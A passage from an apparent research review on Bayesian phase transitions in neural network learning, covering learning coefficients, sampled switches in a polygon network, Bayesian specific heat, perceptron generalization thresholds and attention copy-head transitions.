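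They nevertheless propose that each transition in training has a "Bayesian antecedent", a switch of the posterior between the same two phases at some sample size. The transition from 5 to 5+ is consistent with this only if the local switch near n = 1,590 counts as its antecedent, and that sample size is well above the number of data points used in training.

### Solutions made of separate parts

Suppose a solution consists of N parts that the network can learn separately, and part i lowers the loss by g_i and raises λ by κ_i regardless of which other parts are present. The parts can combine into 2^N possible phases, but if we ignore constant terms, at most N + 1 of these ever dominate the posterior. The posterior adds part i when n/log n reaches κ_i/g_i, so the parts that reduce the loss most per unit of complexity appear first.

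In *the generalization phase diagram*, Dmitry describes this ordering informally. A program of limited complexity should keep the subroutines that matter most per unit of complexity, such as the rule for regular French verbs before the list of irregular ones. His toy task is to recognize words that begin with certain exceptional prefixes. Longer prefixes are more numerous and each matters less, so as complexity grows, the lowest achievable error falls in stages, one for each prefix length. Each stage is a smooth arc rather than a sudden step because a program can memorize half the prefixes of a given length.

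In the (λ, L) plane, equally efficient parts lie along a straight edge of the hull. Without constants, the posterior would add all of these parts at the same sample size, and solutions with only some of them would never dominate the posterior on their own.

### The limit of many phases

If the parts differ in efficiency and there are very many of them, the switches can merge into a smooth curve. Assume a family of phases with a nearly continuous range of λ, where the excess loss over the best attainable is A·λ^(−a) for some positive constants A and a. Ignoring constant terms, the dominant phase minimizes

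n·A·λ^(−a) + λ·log n

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = (a·A·n/log n)^(1/(1+a)). Substituting this into the excess loss shows that it is of order

(log n/n)^(a/(1+a))

This is a power law apart from the logarithm. For a = 1 the exponent is 1/2, but the logarithm makes the slope on a log-log plot slightly shallower, 0.43 at n = 1,000 and 0.46 at n = 1,000,000. The expected prediction error also includes λ/n, which at the minimum is only a/log n times the excess loss.

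Whether the steps remain visible depends on the size of the gaps in λ. Suppose that λ takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, with excess loss 1/λ. The switch from λ = 10 to λ = 11 is at n = 724 and the next is at about n = 898, but the first is about 570 data points wide, so several phases share the posterior at any time and the steps disappear. If each step instead adds 100 to λ for the same reduction in loss, the same two switches are at about n = 129,500 and n = 158,000, and the first is only about 530 data points wide. The learning curve follows the same overall power law, but its steps are visible.

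The result contains a logarithm because the posterior switches late. Choosing λ to minimize the prediction error, A·λ^(−a) + λ/n, instead of the free energy would give an error of order n^(−a/(1+a)). With A = a = 1 and a million data points, the phase with the lowest free energy has about twice the excess prediction error of the best phase in the family.

Two studies of Bayesian learning in high dimensions find the exponent a/(1+a) without the logarithm. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, consider data from a network whose i-th hidden feature has a weight proportional to i^(−b), with b above 1/2. A Bayesian learner recovers a feature only once its signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a threshold, so it recovers the features one after another, and the error drops suddenly each time. After the learner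 has recovered k features, the remaining loss is of order k^(1−2b), which corresponds to a = 2b − 1. Until the learner has recovered every feature, the learner's error falls as n^(−(1−1/(2b))), which is n^(−a/(1+a)). After that, it falls as 1/n.

The logarithm is probably absent because the constant terms differ systematically across such a family. A weak feature produces little curvature in the loss, which lowers the constant term of its phase and offsets the log n penalty. In Nguyen and Barbier's equations, the penalty for learning a feature does not contain n. It depends on how closely the learned direction matches the true one.

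The derivation is heuristic. Simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 features match the predicted errors, but the sampler started with the learnable features already at their true values, so these runs do not test how many features are learnable. The sudden jumps also depend on the activation function. For a single feature, ReLU gives no transition and the absolute value gives a continuous one.

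Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, prove that for a class of even feature functions and d input dimensions, the k-th feature becomes detectable at a sample size of order k^(2b)·d. This agrees with the hull calculation up to the logarithm, since the k-th feature requires on the order of d parameters and lowers the loss by about k^(−2b). The error in recovering the features' directions has plateaus and abrupt drops but follows a power law overall, with the same exponent. The theorem does not establish the same rate for the best possible prediction error.

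A power law with this exponent would not show that competition between free energies produced it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) derives the exponent a/(a+1) from a different assumption: a network learns discrete units of knowledge, each of which needs a fixed number of relevant examples, and the frequencies of these units follow a power law. Other assumptions give other exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this model with a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. In the Domino model, the loss falls as fast with data or training as with the number of parameters, whereas in the quantization model it falls more slowly with data than with parameters. The formula above is also derived from an assumed family of phases, so applying it to a real network would require measuring how the loss of the network's phases falls with λ.

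## Testing a predicted switch by sampling

We can test the switch equation directly on the polygon network, because the losses and learning coefficients of the pentagon and the hexagon are known. The test involves drawing parameters at random from the posterior at several sample sizes, counting how many fall in each phase, and finding the sample size at which the counts cross.

### What a fair test needs

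In a fair test, researchers set the boundaries between phases before looking at the samples. Otherwise, they could move the crossing by relabeling ambiguous parameters. They also have to determine ΔL and Δλ independently of the samples, because the formula describes the log-odds as a smooth curve in n with three adjustable numbers, and such a curve can fit almost any gradual rise.

Each sample size needs many datasets. For the pentagon and the hexagon, the log-odds vary between datasets with a standard deviation of about 4 near the predicted switch, so many posteriors have almost all their mass in one phase. The average share over ten datasets therefore has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Since the average share rises by about 0.16 percentage points per data point, ten datasets at one sample size locate the crossing to within about 80 data points. A hundred datasets would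 reduce this error to about 25 data points.

The sampler also has to move between phases. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods step from one parameter to the next, and in the long run they visit each region in proportion to its posterior mass. A chain that cannot leave its starting region gives no information about the other regions' mass. Leaving gets harder as n grows, because n multiplies the loss in the exponent of the posterior density. If every path between two phases passes through parameters whose loss is higher by 0.01, the density there is lower by a factor of about 22,000 at n = 1,000 and more than 10¹⁷ at n = 4,000.

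### Sampling the polygon network

Chen and colleagues meet most of these conditions. They take ΔL from their exact loss formula and Δλ from a count of flat directions, so neither depends on posterior samples. The constant term is less well supported because it requires an assumption about the prior.

Two counts define the phases. The first, k, is the number of corners in the convex hull of the six columns of W, drawn as points in the plane, and the other, σ, is the number of positive biases. A parameter with k = 5 and σ = 0 is classed as a pentagon, one with k = 5 and σ = 1 as 5+, and one with k = 6 and σ = 0 as a hexagon. With six inputs there are ten such regions, and samples that fit none of them are classed as "other".

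Chen and colleagues keep the standard normal prior. They use the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) to run six chains from random starting points on each of the ten datasets at each sample size. This sampler treats the parameter as a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is minus the log of the posterior density. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path until it begins to double back, and picks the next parameter value from that path.

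Each chain runs for 500 iterations of burn-in and then 5,000 more, every tenth of which is kept. That leaves 3,000 sampled parameters per dataset and 30,000 per sample size.

The hexagon's average share overtakes the pentagon's between n = 600 and n = 700. The predicted crossing, n = 601, is at the lower edge of this range. With ten datasets per sample size, the experiment could not distinguish a true crossing at 601 from one at 650, so the data could not show a closer match.

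Two smaller networks provide further checks. With four inputs, the square reconstructs everything perfectly, and Chen and colleagues predict that it dominates at every n. Their argument is incomplete, because higher loss alone does not rule out a simpler solution dominating at small n. But a solution that ignores one of the four inputs accumulates 8 more units of total squared error than the square over only 100 data points, and the samples match the prediction.

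With five inputs, the samples show the predicted switch from the square to the pentagon. This check is loose because the square's learning coefficient is uncertain. With the prior terms as constants, the predicted switch could fall anywhere between n = 186 and n = 383.

### Errors in classification and sampling

Chen and colleagues warn that their method of counting corners makes mistakes, but the geometry leaves a comfortable margin between the pentagon and the hexagon. The pentagon's corners are 1.17 from the origin, and the middle of each edge is 0.95 away. Its sixth arrow can move without raising the loss only within about 0.3 of the origin, so it would have to become roughly three times as long to count as a sixth corner. One of the hexagon's arrows would have to shrink to half its length before the hexagon counted as a pentagon.

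The squares are harder to classify. Their four corner biases are exactly zero, so a small disturbance can make one positive and change σ. The labels also don't record how many corners are dead, and a square with a dead corner can have a hull with only three corners. Chen and colleagues therefore ignored the biases entirely for networks with four inputs. For networks with five, they counted a sample as 4+ only if any arrow with a positive bias was shorter than 0.5. These changes are sensible, but they make the boundaries somewhat less independent of the experiment.

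To check the labels, they used t-SNE, a method that plots many-dimensional points on a plane so that similar points form clusters. They defined the distance between two samples as the number of biases whose signs differ, plus the difference that remains between the weight matrices after rotating and reordering the arrows to match. Two hexagons with different orientations therefore land in the same cluster. They examined several samples from each cluster and found that the largest cluster consisted of pentagons at n = 500 and hexagons at n = 700. These inspections place the switch between 500 and 700, but the narrower range of 600 to 700 relies on the automatic labels.

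Below about n = 400, the samples are too spread out to classify reliably, and squares with dead corners also begin to take up noticeable posterior mass. The predicted switch from 4+ to 5 falls in this range, so the experiment with six inputs tests only one global switch well.

With large samples, the problem is that chains get stuck in one phase. In the runs that Chen and colleagues use for their curves, every chain visits the phases that the other chains find. At n = 4,000, however, most chains begin in the 5+ phase and rarely leave it, and only one of those chains finds the hexagon. The hexagon's sampled share then depends mainly on how many chains happened to start there. The formula gives odds of more than 10²⁰ to 1 for the hexagon over 5+ at this sample size, but the sampled shares can't test that prediction. NUTS could test this switch only because the switch falls between the sample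 sizes at which the posterior is too diffuse and those at which the chains get stuck.

### The missing factor of one half

Whether 601 matches the sampled range depends on an unresolved question of scale, because the printed likelihood has a factor of one half that the printed losses lack. Calculating the loss of 4+ confirms that the printed losses are full squared errors. A plain square reconstructs four of the six inputs perfectly and ignores two. An ignored input has an average squared error of 1/3, the mean of x² for x between 0 and 1, so ignoring two of the six gives a loss of 1/9, or 0.111. Giving one of the ignored inputs a positive bias lowers this by 1/144 to 0.10417, which is the printed loss of 4+.

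If the sampler used the likelihood as printed, the prior-only prediction is about 1,317 instead of 601, and it clearly fails. It would give the hexagon an average share of about 3% at n = 700, where the hexagon already leads in the samples. It would also put the switch beyond 1,200, the largest sample size in the experiments. If the sampler used the full squared error, the prediction of 601 stands, and only the printed likelihood is wrong.

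It is unclear from the published record which scale the sampler used. Susan Wei, one of Chen's coauthors, still lists the paper on her website as an October 2023 preprint, with a link to code and no correction.

The match itself cannot decide the question either, because the constant term is so uncertain. In the table, the limiting constants include the curvature and volume terms as well as the prior:

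| Log-likelihood per data point | Switch with prior-only constant | Switch with limiting constants | Δc needed for a switch at 600 to 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full squared error | 601 | about 110 | 2.7 to 4.6 |
| Half the squared error | about 1,317 | about 220 | −3.4 to −2.6 |

On the full scale, the prior-only constant of 2.75 is just large enough to put the switch in the observed range, while the limiting constant of −4.78 is too low by at least 7.5. On the half scale, the limiting constant of −5.82 is too low by only 2.4 to 3.2. The limiting constants leave out the extra room that the pentagon's sixth arrow has at these sample sizes, so they should be somewhat too low on either scale. Someone who used the likelihood as printed and included every known part of the constant would therefore find the samples no more surprising than someone who used 601.

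One detail slightly favors the half scale. In one run at n = 1,000, Chen and colleagues found a minor cluster of pentagons among the hexagons. On the full scale, about 30% of datasets would give the pentagon at least 1% of the posterior at that size. On the half scale, with the constant adjusted so that the switch falls at 650, about 73% would. Distinguishing between these percentages would take more than one run.

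The saved samples could show which loss scale applies, without any new theory. Within one phase, the total log loss of the sampled parameters exceeds that of the best parameter by about λ on average. For hexagons at n = 1,000, the excess squared error per data point should therefore be about 0.0085 on the full scale and 0.017 on the half scale. The shares in individual datasets should also differ. At the crossing, about 40% of posteriors should have between 10% and 90% of their mass in each phase on the full scale, compared with about 70% on the half scale. The network with five inputs could also be compared, because halving the loss moves its predicted range from 186–383 to 420–861.

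The numerical agreement deserves little weight until someone checks it. The samples still show a switch between the two phases in the theory, in the predicted direction and at a moderate sample size. They support the prior-only formula to within a factor of about two, which is much weaker agreement than an error of 10%.

### Locating a switch by changing the temperature

A sampled switch in a different network avoids some of these problems. In 2015, Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, in *Estimating a minimum required sample size for Bayesian learning*, studied a radial basis function network, a regression model that adds up bell-shaped bumps. Bump k has a height a_k, a center μ_k and a number b_k that controls its width:

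g(x) = Σ a_k · exp(−b_k·(x − μ_k)²/2)

Tokuda and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 101 points each from a true function with two bumps, then fitted models with one bump and with two. The noise had a precision (one divided by the variance) of γ = 10⁶, so its standard deviation was 0.001.

They kept the number of points fixed and varied the weight of the data by raising the likelihood to a power β, which corresponds to an inverse temperature in physics. At β = 0 the data have no influence and the distribution is the prior, while β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior.

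They sampled these distributions with exchange Monte Carlo, which runs copies of a chain at many values of β at once and occasionally swaps the parameters of two copies. Copies with a small β cross barriers easily, and the swaps carry the parameters they reach to copies with a large β. The swap rule leaves each copy's target distribution unchanged. This method addresses the trapping that occurred in the polygon chains at n = 4,000.

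Tokuda and colleagues introduced a quantity called the Bayesian specific heat. It is the rate at which the average total loss rises with the temperature 1/β, and it equals

C = β² · Var(n·L_n)

where the variance is over parameters drawn at that temperature. Within one phase, the average total loss exceeds its minimum by about λ/β. If the phase is minimally singular, for example, each of the 2λ directions that lead off its set of best parameters contributes 1/(2β). The slope with respect to 1/β is therefore λ, so a plot of C against the amount of data should be flat wherever one phase dominates. The guarantee is weak at small samples, because the error term shrinks only as 1/√(log n), which is still 0.47 at n = 101.

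Near a switch, the specific heat has a peak. If the posterior is evenly split between two phases, the difference between their average losses adds to the variance. In terms of the switch equation, the addition at β = 1 is

(n·ΔL − Δλ)² / 4

This is about 29 for the pentagon and the hexagon at n = 601, on top of a baseline of about 8. A peak of that size would be easy to detect, even without a way to assign samples to phases.

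In the experiment, the specific heat of the two-bump model was roughly constant over three ranges and changed sharply between them. With the least data, the posterior was too vague to locate any bump. In the middle range, the model used its two bumps to represent a single one. With the most data, it recovered both. The one-bump model showed only the sharp change at the low end, which Tokuda and colleagues attribute to the prior. This control shows that a sudden change in a posterior need not be a switch between competing solutions.

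The learning coefficients fit this description. A one-bump model has three parameters and no flat directions, so λ = 3/2. A model with two distinct bumps has six parameters and λ = 3. In the middle range, λ is at most 2, because one bump can have zero height, which leaves its width and center free.

*Effects of Measurement Noise on Bayesian Spectral Deconvolution* (Tokuda, 2017) describes two ways a pair of bumps can produce the same curve as a single bump. Either one has zero height, or both have the same center and width and their heights add up to the single bump's height. On a plot of μ₁ against μ₂, the zero-height solutions form a cross, and the solutions with matching centers lie where its arms meet. Once the data separate the two bumps, the posterior shrinks to two points, one for each way of numbering the bumps.

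The free energies of the one-bump and two-bump models cross near the upper sharp change, where the product n·β·γ is about 10⁴. Tokuda and colleagues call this product the effective data amount and treat 10⁴ as the minimum needed to find both bumps. They calculated both free energies numerically rather than predicting the crossing from losses and learning coefficients. The experiment therefore supports the claim that phases exist and have the expected coefficients, but it does not test whether the switch equation gives the right sample size.

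### What temperature can stand in for

Changing the inverse temperature β acts like changing the sample size n because both multiply the log-likelihood. The volume argument behind the learning coefficient λ also applies at other temperatures, with nβ in place of n, so the complexity penalty is λ·log(nβ). The noise precision γ multiplies the squared error in the same way. Apart from constants, the average free energy of each phase therefore depends on n, β and γ only through their product.

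This means that 10⁴ is not a number of data points. The crossing occurs at β of about 0.0001. With 101 points, this corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred times the real noise. The crossing would correspond to 10,000 points if the standard deviation were 1, but to one hundredth of a point at the precision Tokuda and colleagues used.

Changing the temperature reproduces the average balance between phases but not the variation between datasets. For example, we could imitate 601 data points in the polygon network by taking 60,100 points and setting β to 0.01. The mean difference in fit and the complexity penalty would be the same. But the random part of the log-odds would have a standard deviation of 0.42 instead of 4.2, because averaging over a hundred times as many points cancels most of the noise. The crossing would therefore vary between datasets by about 23 data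 points instead of 230.

In general, tempering multiplies this variation by √β. At the crossing in the radial basis function experiment, this factor is 0.01, so close agreement among the 100 datasets would not show that 100 real, noisier datasets would switch together. A tempered posterior also contains no new inputs, so it cannot show what happens when a small sample misses an important region by chance.

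The lack of variation helps when testing the formula's average prediction. A tempered version of the polygon experiment could locate the mean crossing with far fewer datasets, and comparing its results with those from ordinary samples would separate errors in the formula from chance variation in the data. The experiment would still leave uncertainty about the factor of one half, which has the same effect as a factor of two in the assumed noise precision.

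Tokuda writes the dependence on precision explicitly. If b is the precision and E is half the mean squared error, the part of the free energy that depends on the number of bumps is

b·n·E + λ·log n

plus smaller terms. Higher precision gives more weight to the fit, so the posterior favors more bumps. His application is to physical spectra, in which two nearby peaks can look like one when the measurement is noisy. He estimates the precision along with the number of peaks, because assuming the wrong noise level leads to the wrong number.

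The same dependence strongly affects the polygon network. The best hexagon has a squared error of 0.048 over six outputs, which corresponds to a precision of about 125 per output. With that precision in the likelihood, the hexagon would gain about 1.3 nats on the pentagon per data point, and the prior-only formula would give a switch at about n = 4. The formula is unreliable at such a small n, but the comparison shows that the critical sample size near 600 depends on the assumed noise level as well as the network.

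*Minimum required data amount in Bayesian inference* (Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, 2015), a later paper from the same year, describes the changes more cautiously as "crossovers or phase transitions". A crossover stays gradual however large the system is. At a single finite sample size, a steep crossover and a rounded phase transition look alike. Telling them apart would require checking whether the relative width of the change keeps shrinking across a series of models with increasing Δλ.

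### A conflicting definition of specific heat

More recent work attaches the name "specific heat" to a different quantity. Plummer (2025), in *Thermodynamic Characterizations of Singular Bayesian Models*, identifies it with the singular fluctuation ν, which Watanabe uses to describe how much the log-likelihood of individual data points varies across the posterior. At β = 1 it is

ν = ½ · Σ Var(log p(x_i|w))

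The specific heat used by Tokuda and colleagues is the variance of the total log-likelihood, whereas ν is the sum of the variances of its separate terms. These differ because the terms are correlated. Plummer's derivation equates the variance of the sum with the sum of the variances, which is correct only if the covariances sum to zero.

A normal distribution with an unknown mean and an assumed variance of 1 shows the difference. With a flat prior, the posterior variance of the mean is 1/n, so the total log-likelihood has a variance of exactly 1/2, which is also the learning coefficient. The sum of the separate variances is close to the variance of the data, and ν is half that sum. If the data have a variance of 1, as assumed, ν is also about 1/2 and the two definitions seem to agree. If the data have a variance of 4, ν is about 2, while the variance of the total is still 1/2.

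Plummer also applies the power β to the prior. Lowering β then weakens the prior as well as the influence of the data, whereas using a smaller dataset leaves the prior unchanged. As β approaches zero, a standard normal prior spreads out without limit. A peak in ν at some β therefore need not correspond to a switch at any sample size.

Still, ν can help detect a switch. In experiments on mixtures, matrix factorization and a ReLU regression, Plummer reports changes resembling phase transitions as the temperature varies. He also proposes tracking the posterior mass in a chosen singular region as β changes, the counterpart of plotting a phase's share against n. But ν gives a much weaker signal than the specific heat of Tokuda and colleagues. For an even split between the pentagon and the hexagon at n = 601, ν rises by only about 2, compared with 29 for the variance of the total. This is because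 small differences on many data points add up in the total but contribute little to the separate variances.

### Sample size and training time

None of these sampling experiments measures what happens as training proceeds. When Chen and colleagues trained the polygon network with SGD, they kept n at 1,000 and used batches of 20 for 4,500 passes, or 225,000 steps. They ran 30 random seeds from a square with added noise and 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at n = 100. They never saw the switch from the pentagon to the hexagon, though they say it may happen with a low probability per step. Levine points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. In September 2026 he still listed the connection between them as an open problem, called "Opposing staircases". He suggests starting with deep linear networks, whose training stages have exact formulas.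 Even there, the plateaus lie near saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. At such a point, the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most slightly higher does not shrink to zero as the allowed increase does. The usual definition of the local learning coefficient therefore fails, and part of the problem is to find a replacement.

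## Switches in networks that grow with the data

The switch equation applies to models with a fixed number of parameters, such as the polygon network, which has 18 regardless of the sample size. Many large networks have about as many parameters as data points, and for them Δλ·log n can greatly overstate the penalty on a more complex solution. Statistical physicists have studied switches in such networks since around 1990. They let the number of parameters N and the sample size n grow together at a fixed ratio ρ = n/N, and look for a critical ratio instead of a critical sample size.

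*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, explains why the number of examples, n, and the number of parameters have to grow together. If n stays fixed while the number of parameters increases, the data constrain the network less and less, and theory gives no useful bound on the error. If the ratio is fixed instead, one can ask how well a large network predicts with half as many examples as parameters, or with ten times as many.

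### Why log n overstates the cost

A perceptron multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Suppose one perceptron, the teacher, labels n random inputs without noise, and another, the student, learns from these labels. If the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of all inputs, it agrees on all n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n.

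When the weights are continuous, only their direction affects the output. The fraction of directions with error at most ε shrinks in proportion to ε^(N−1), so the learning coefficient λ is N − 1. With N = 1,000 weights and n = 10,000 examples, the free energy estimate λ log n is about 9,200. But maximizing the fraction of directions times (1 − ε)^n over ε gives a free energy of only about 2,200.

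The constant term accounts for most of the difference. For small errors, the marginal likelihood is proportional to the integral of ε^(N−2)·e^(−nε), which is (N − 2)!/n^(N−1). The negative logarithm of the factorial is about −N log N + N, so the N log n penalty becomes N log(n/N) plus terms proportional to N. In a fixed model, −N log N is constant and eventually becomes small compared with N log n, but when N grows with n, it cancels most of the penalty.

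Fit and entropy (the log volume of parameters with a given accuracy) are then both proportional to N, so the balance between them depends only on ρ. But this perceptron has no switch. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) approximates its entropy per weight at error ε as log ε, and its loss of fit per weight as ρε. Entropy minus loss of fit is greatest at ε = 1/ρ, so the error falls smoothly as data accumulate.

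### The binary perceptron

If every weight must be +1 or −1, the error drops suddenly. There are 2^N possible students, and the teacher is one of them. A single point has a learning coefficient of zero, because its prior probability, 2^(−N), does not shrink as n grows. The switch equation would therefore have no log n term, and the teacher's whole penalty, N log 2, would be in the constant.

The overlap R is the average over all weights of the student's weight times the teacher's. It is 1 if all weights agree and 0 if half of them do. For random inputs the error is ε = arccos(R)/π. The number of students with overlap R is about e^(N·s(R)), where the entropy per weight is

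s(R) = −((1 − R)/2)·log((1 − R)/2) − ((1 + R)/2)·log((1 + R)/2)

Multiplying this number by (1 − ε)^n gives the expected number of students with overlap R that fit all the data, about e^(N·g(R)), where

g(R) = s(R) + ρ·log(1 − arccos(R)/π)

The first term measures entropy and the second fit. At R = 1 both are zero, since there is only one teacher and it always fits. The function has another maximum at a lower overlap, where each student is less likely to fit but there are many more of them:

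| ρ = n/N | Overlap at the lower maximum | Error there | g there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% | 0.157 |
| 1.245 | 0.61 | 29% | 0.065 |
| 1.448 | 0.70 | 25% | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.77 | 22% | −0.041 |

Between the two maxima, g is negative because even students very close to the teacher rarely fit all the data. A student that differs from the teacher in one of 1,000 weights has an error of about 2%. It fits all 1,245 examples with probability about 10^(−11), and there are only 1,000 such students.

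The lower maximum reaches zero at ρ = 1.448. Physicists call this an annealed threshold because it comes from averaging the number of students over datasets. In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin calculated it as 1.44797 and showed that the expected number of other students that fit the data grows exponentially with N below this ratio and vanishes above it. When the expected number vanishes, so does the probability that any such student exists, which makes this ratio a rigorous upper bound on the true threshold. Baum and Lyuu had proved a weaker bound of 2.0821 in 1991, in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*.

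The true threshold is lower because a few unusual datasets leave an enormous number of students and dominate the average. The replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, averages the logarithm of the number instead. For this perceptron, it gives the log number of remaining students, per weight, as

log 2 − r(1 + R)/2 + E[log cosh(r + z√r)] − ρ·E[h(Φ(z·√(R/(1 − R))))]

Here z is a standard normal variable, Φ is its cumulative distribution function, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The overlap R and the auxiliary number r are chosen so that the derivatives with respect to both are zero. Solving these equations numerically at ρ = 1.245 gives R = 0.69 and r = 1.57. The first three terms add up to 0.490, and the last is 1.245 × 0.394, which is also 0.490. The log number is therefore zero at this ratio, which confirms the threshold of 1.245 in *Learning by Steering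 the Neural Dynamics* (2025). *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) gives a slightly different value, 1.249.

At the threshold, the error of a typical student drops from about 26% to zero. With 1,000 weights and 1,245 examples, the expected number of other students that fit the data is about e^65, even though hardly any fit a typical dataset.

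The threshold also follows from the link between free energy and accumulated prediction loss. The expectation that multiplies ρ in the replica formula, 0.394, is the average log loss on the next label. The total loss from predicting the labels one at a time reaches the teacher's free energy, N log 2, at n = 1.245N. Each label adds at most log 2 to this total on average, so the switch cannot happen before n = N.

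### Why the old solution can persist

Beyond the threshold, the low-overlap solution can remain a local minimum of the free energy. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes this for a binary perceptron whose training is so noisy that each example has little influence. The inverse temperature β and ρ then matter only through their product, and the free energy per weight, in units of the temperature, is βρ·arccos(R)/π − s(R). The low-overlap minimum is the deeper one up to βρ = 1.69 and disappears at βρ = 2.08.

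A sampler that changes one weight at a time has to pass through every overlap between the two minima. When the minima are equally deep, the barrier between them is about 0.055 per weight. With 1,000 weights, the least likely intermediate overlap is about 10^24 times less probable than either minimum, so the sampler would get stuck, as the polygon chains did at n = 4,000. Once βρ exceeds 2.08, the free energy keeps decreasing as the overlap with the teacher increases.

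Without noise, the replica equations still have a low-overlap solution up to about ρ = 1.49. Approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm whose progress these equations describe, cannot find the teacher below that value. *Optimal Errors* leaves open whether any other efficient algorithm can find it between the two thresholds.

Simple local search can also get stuck. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), by Sompolinsky and colleagues, found that at intermediate sample sizes the perfect solution coexists with a metastable spin-glass state, which can trap a search in many places. Arai, Ohzeki and Tanaka (2021), in *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations*, attribute the frequent failures of local search to exponentially many local minima. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* adds that even students that fit all the data are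 typically isolated from one another, and that the teacher differs from the rest only in its accuracy on new inputs.

### Specialization in wide networks

*Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (Schwarze and Hertz, 1993) studies networks whose output is the majority vote of many hidden units. The error drops discontinuously at a number of examples proportional to the number of weights, whether the weights are binary or continuous.

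*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a more realistic two-layer network with d inputs and k hidden units, where k is proportional to d. The network has about kd weights, which scales as d², so the control parameter is n/d². A teacher with the same architecture generates the labels, and the student's prior matches the distribution of the teacher's weights.

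The student can fit the data in two ways. In the "universal" solution, it learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, and its error is the same whether the weights are binary or Gaussian. In the "specialised" solution, individual hidden units line up with the teacher's. Barbier and colleagues explain the difference by expanding the activation function in Hermite polynomials, a standard series for functions of Gaussian variables. The student can learn the terms up to second order from the combinations alone. The higher-order terms act like noise until the units line up, and then they improve prediction.

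The predicted switch occurs at the smallest n/d² for which the specialised solution has the lower free energy. For ReLU units, Gaussian weights, k = d/2, label noise with variance 0.1 and output weights all equal to 1, this ratio is about 5.54. With d = 150 inputs, that is about 125,000 examples, or 11 per weight.

Barbier and colleagues checked the predictions for a network of this size with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, averaging over nine training sets. Chains that started at the teacher's weights had the error predicted for the specialised solution, and chains that started at random had the error predicted for the universal one. The experiment supports both predicted errors but does not test the value of 5.54, because the randomly started chains never crossed to the specialised solution.

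*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) finds a sequence of switches when the output weights differ, much as Nguyen and Barbier found for features of different strengths. With output weights of ±3/√5 and ±1/√5, the stronger units line up at one sample size and the weaker units at a larger one. With a continuous range of output weights, there are infinitely many switches.

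For some teachers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, need training time exponential in d to find the specialised solution. Results for Gaussian output weights were inconclusive. An efficient message-passing algorithm reaches the universal solution's error on both sides of the switch, but by design it cannot find the specialised solution.

Barbier and colleagues do not expect their theory to be exact, unlike the replica formulas for perceptrons, which mathematicians have proved. For example, when the activation is purely quadratic and the weights are Gaussian, the theory predicts that the units line up, which contradicts a rigorous result. Its free energy in that case is within 1% of the correct value, but even an error that small could noticeably shift a predicted switch if the free energies of the two solutions cross at a shallow angle.

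*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to networks with several hidden layers. Each layer has its own transition, and the layers closest to the input specialise first.

### Copy heads in attention

Current language models are transformers, which use attention to determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. Some attention circuits, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. Their first layer copies information from each token to the next. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how a network learns this copying step.

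Their model has a single attention layer. Each data point is a sequence of L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V, and the correct output at each position is the preceding token. They describe the attention pattern as a mixture of equal attention to all positions and attention only to the preceding one. The softmax function in standard attention makes the weights at each position add up to 1, so one number, a, determines the mixture. It is 0 when attention is uniform and √L when all attention goes to the preceding position. This number is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the phases.

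Integrating over the network's weights gives a posterior for a proportional to exp(−χL·A(a)). The factor χ rescales the noise and the prior variances together. In the limit of large L, the function A(a) is

½·[ (1/g_W)·log²((1 + a√L)/(1 − a/√L)) − fit(a, n) ]

where g_W sets the prior variance of the attention weights and n is the number of training sequences. The logarithm is squared because of the Gaussian prior on attention scores. For one position to outweigh L − 1 others, its score has to be higher by about log L, and the prior penalizes the square of this difference. The fit term grows with n and favors copying.

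The deepest minimum of A is close to uniform attention at small n and at a much higher value of a at large n. The predicted switch occurs when the two minima are equally deep, at a sample size of order L·log²L. Physicists call such a jump between separate minima a first-order transition.

Lavie and colleagues tested the theory with L = 25, V = 5 and an embedding dimension of 10,000. They trained ten networks at each of 14 sample sizes from 1 to 800 sequences, first with Adam and then with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to gradient descent so that it samples from the posterior. The loss dropped abruptly and *a* jumped near 300 sequences, as predicted.

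The formula for A gives a slightly earlier switch. If we set both of the theory's weight scales to 1, which reproduces its published thresholds for a simpler kind of attention, the two minima are equally deep at about n = 280, and the order parameter jumps there from 0.08 to 0.77. The minimum near uniform attention disappears just above n = 300, so a network can get stuck in it only over a narrow range of sample sizes. The nearest sample sizes in the experiment were 275, 300 and 400, which are too far apart to show whether networks switch when the minima are equally deep or when the old one disappears.

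The SGLD runs do not settle this either, because each started from the solution Adam had found. At n = 280, the barrier between the minima lowers the posterior density by a factor of about 10^11, so the sampler is unlikely to cross it. Agreement between Adam and SGLD near the switch is therefore weak evidence that the posterior has switched.

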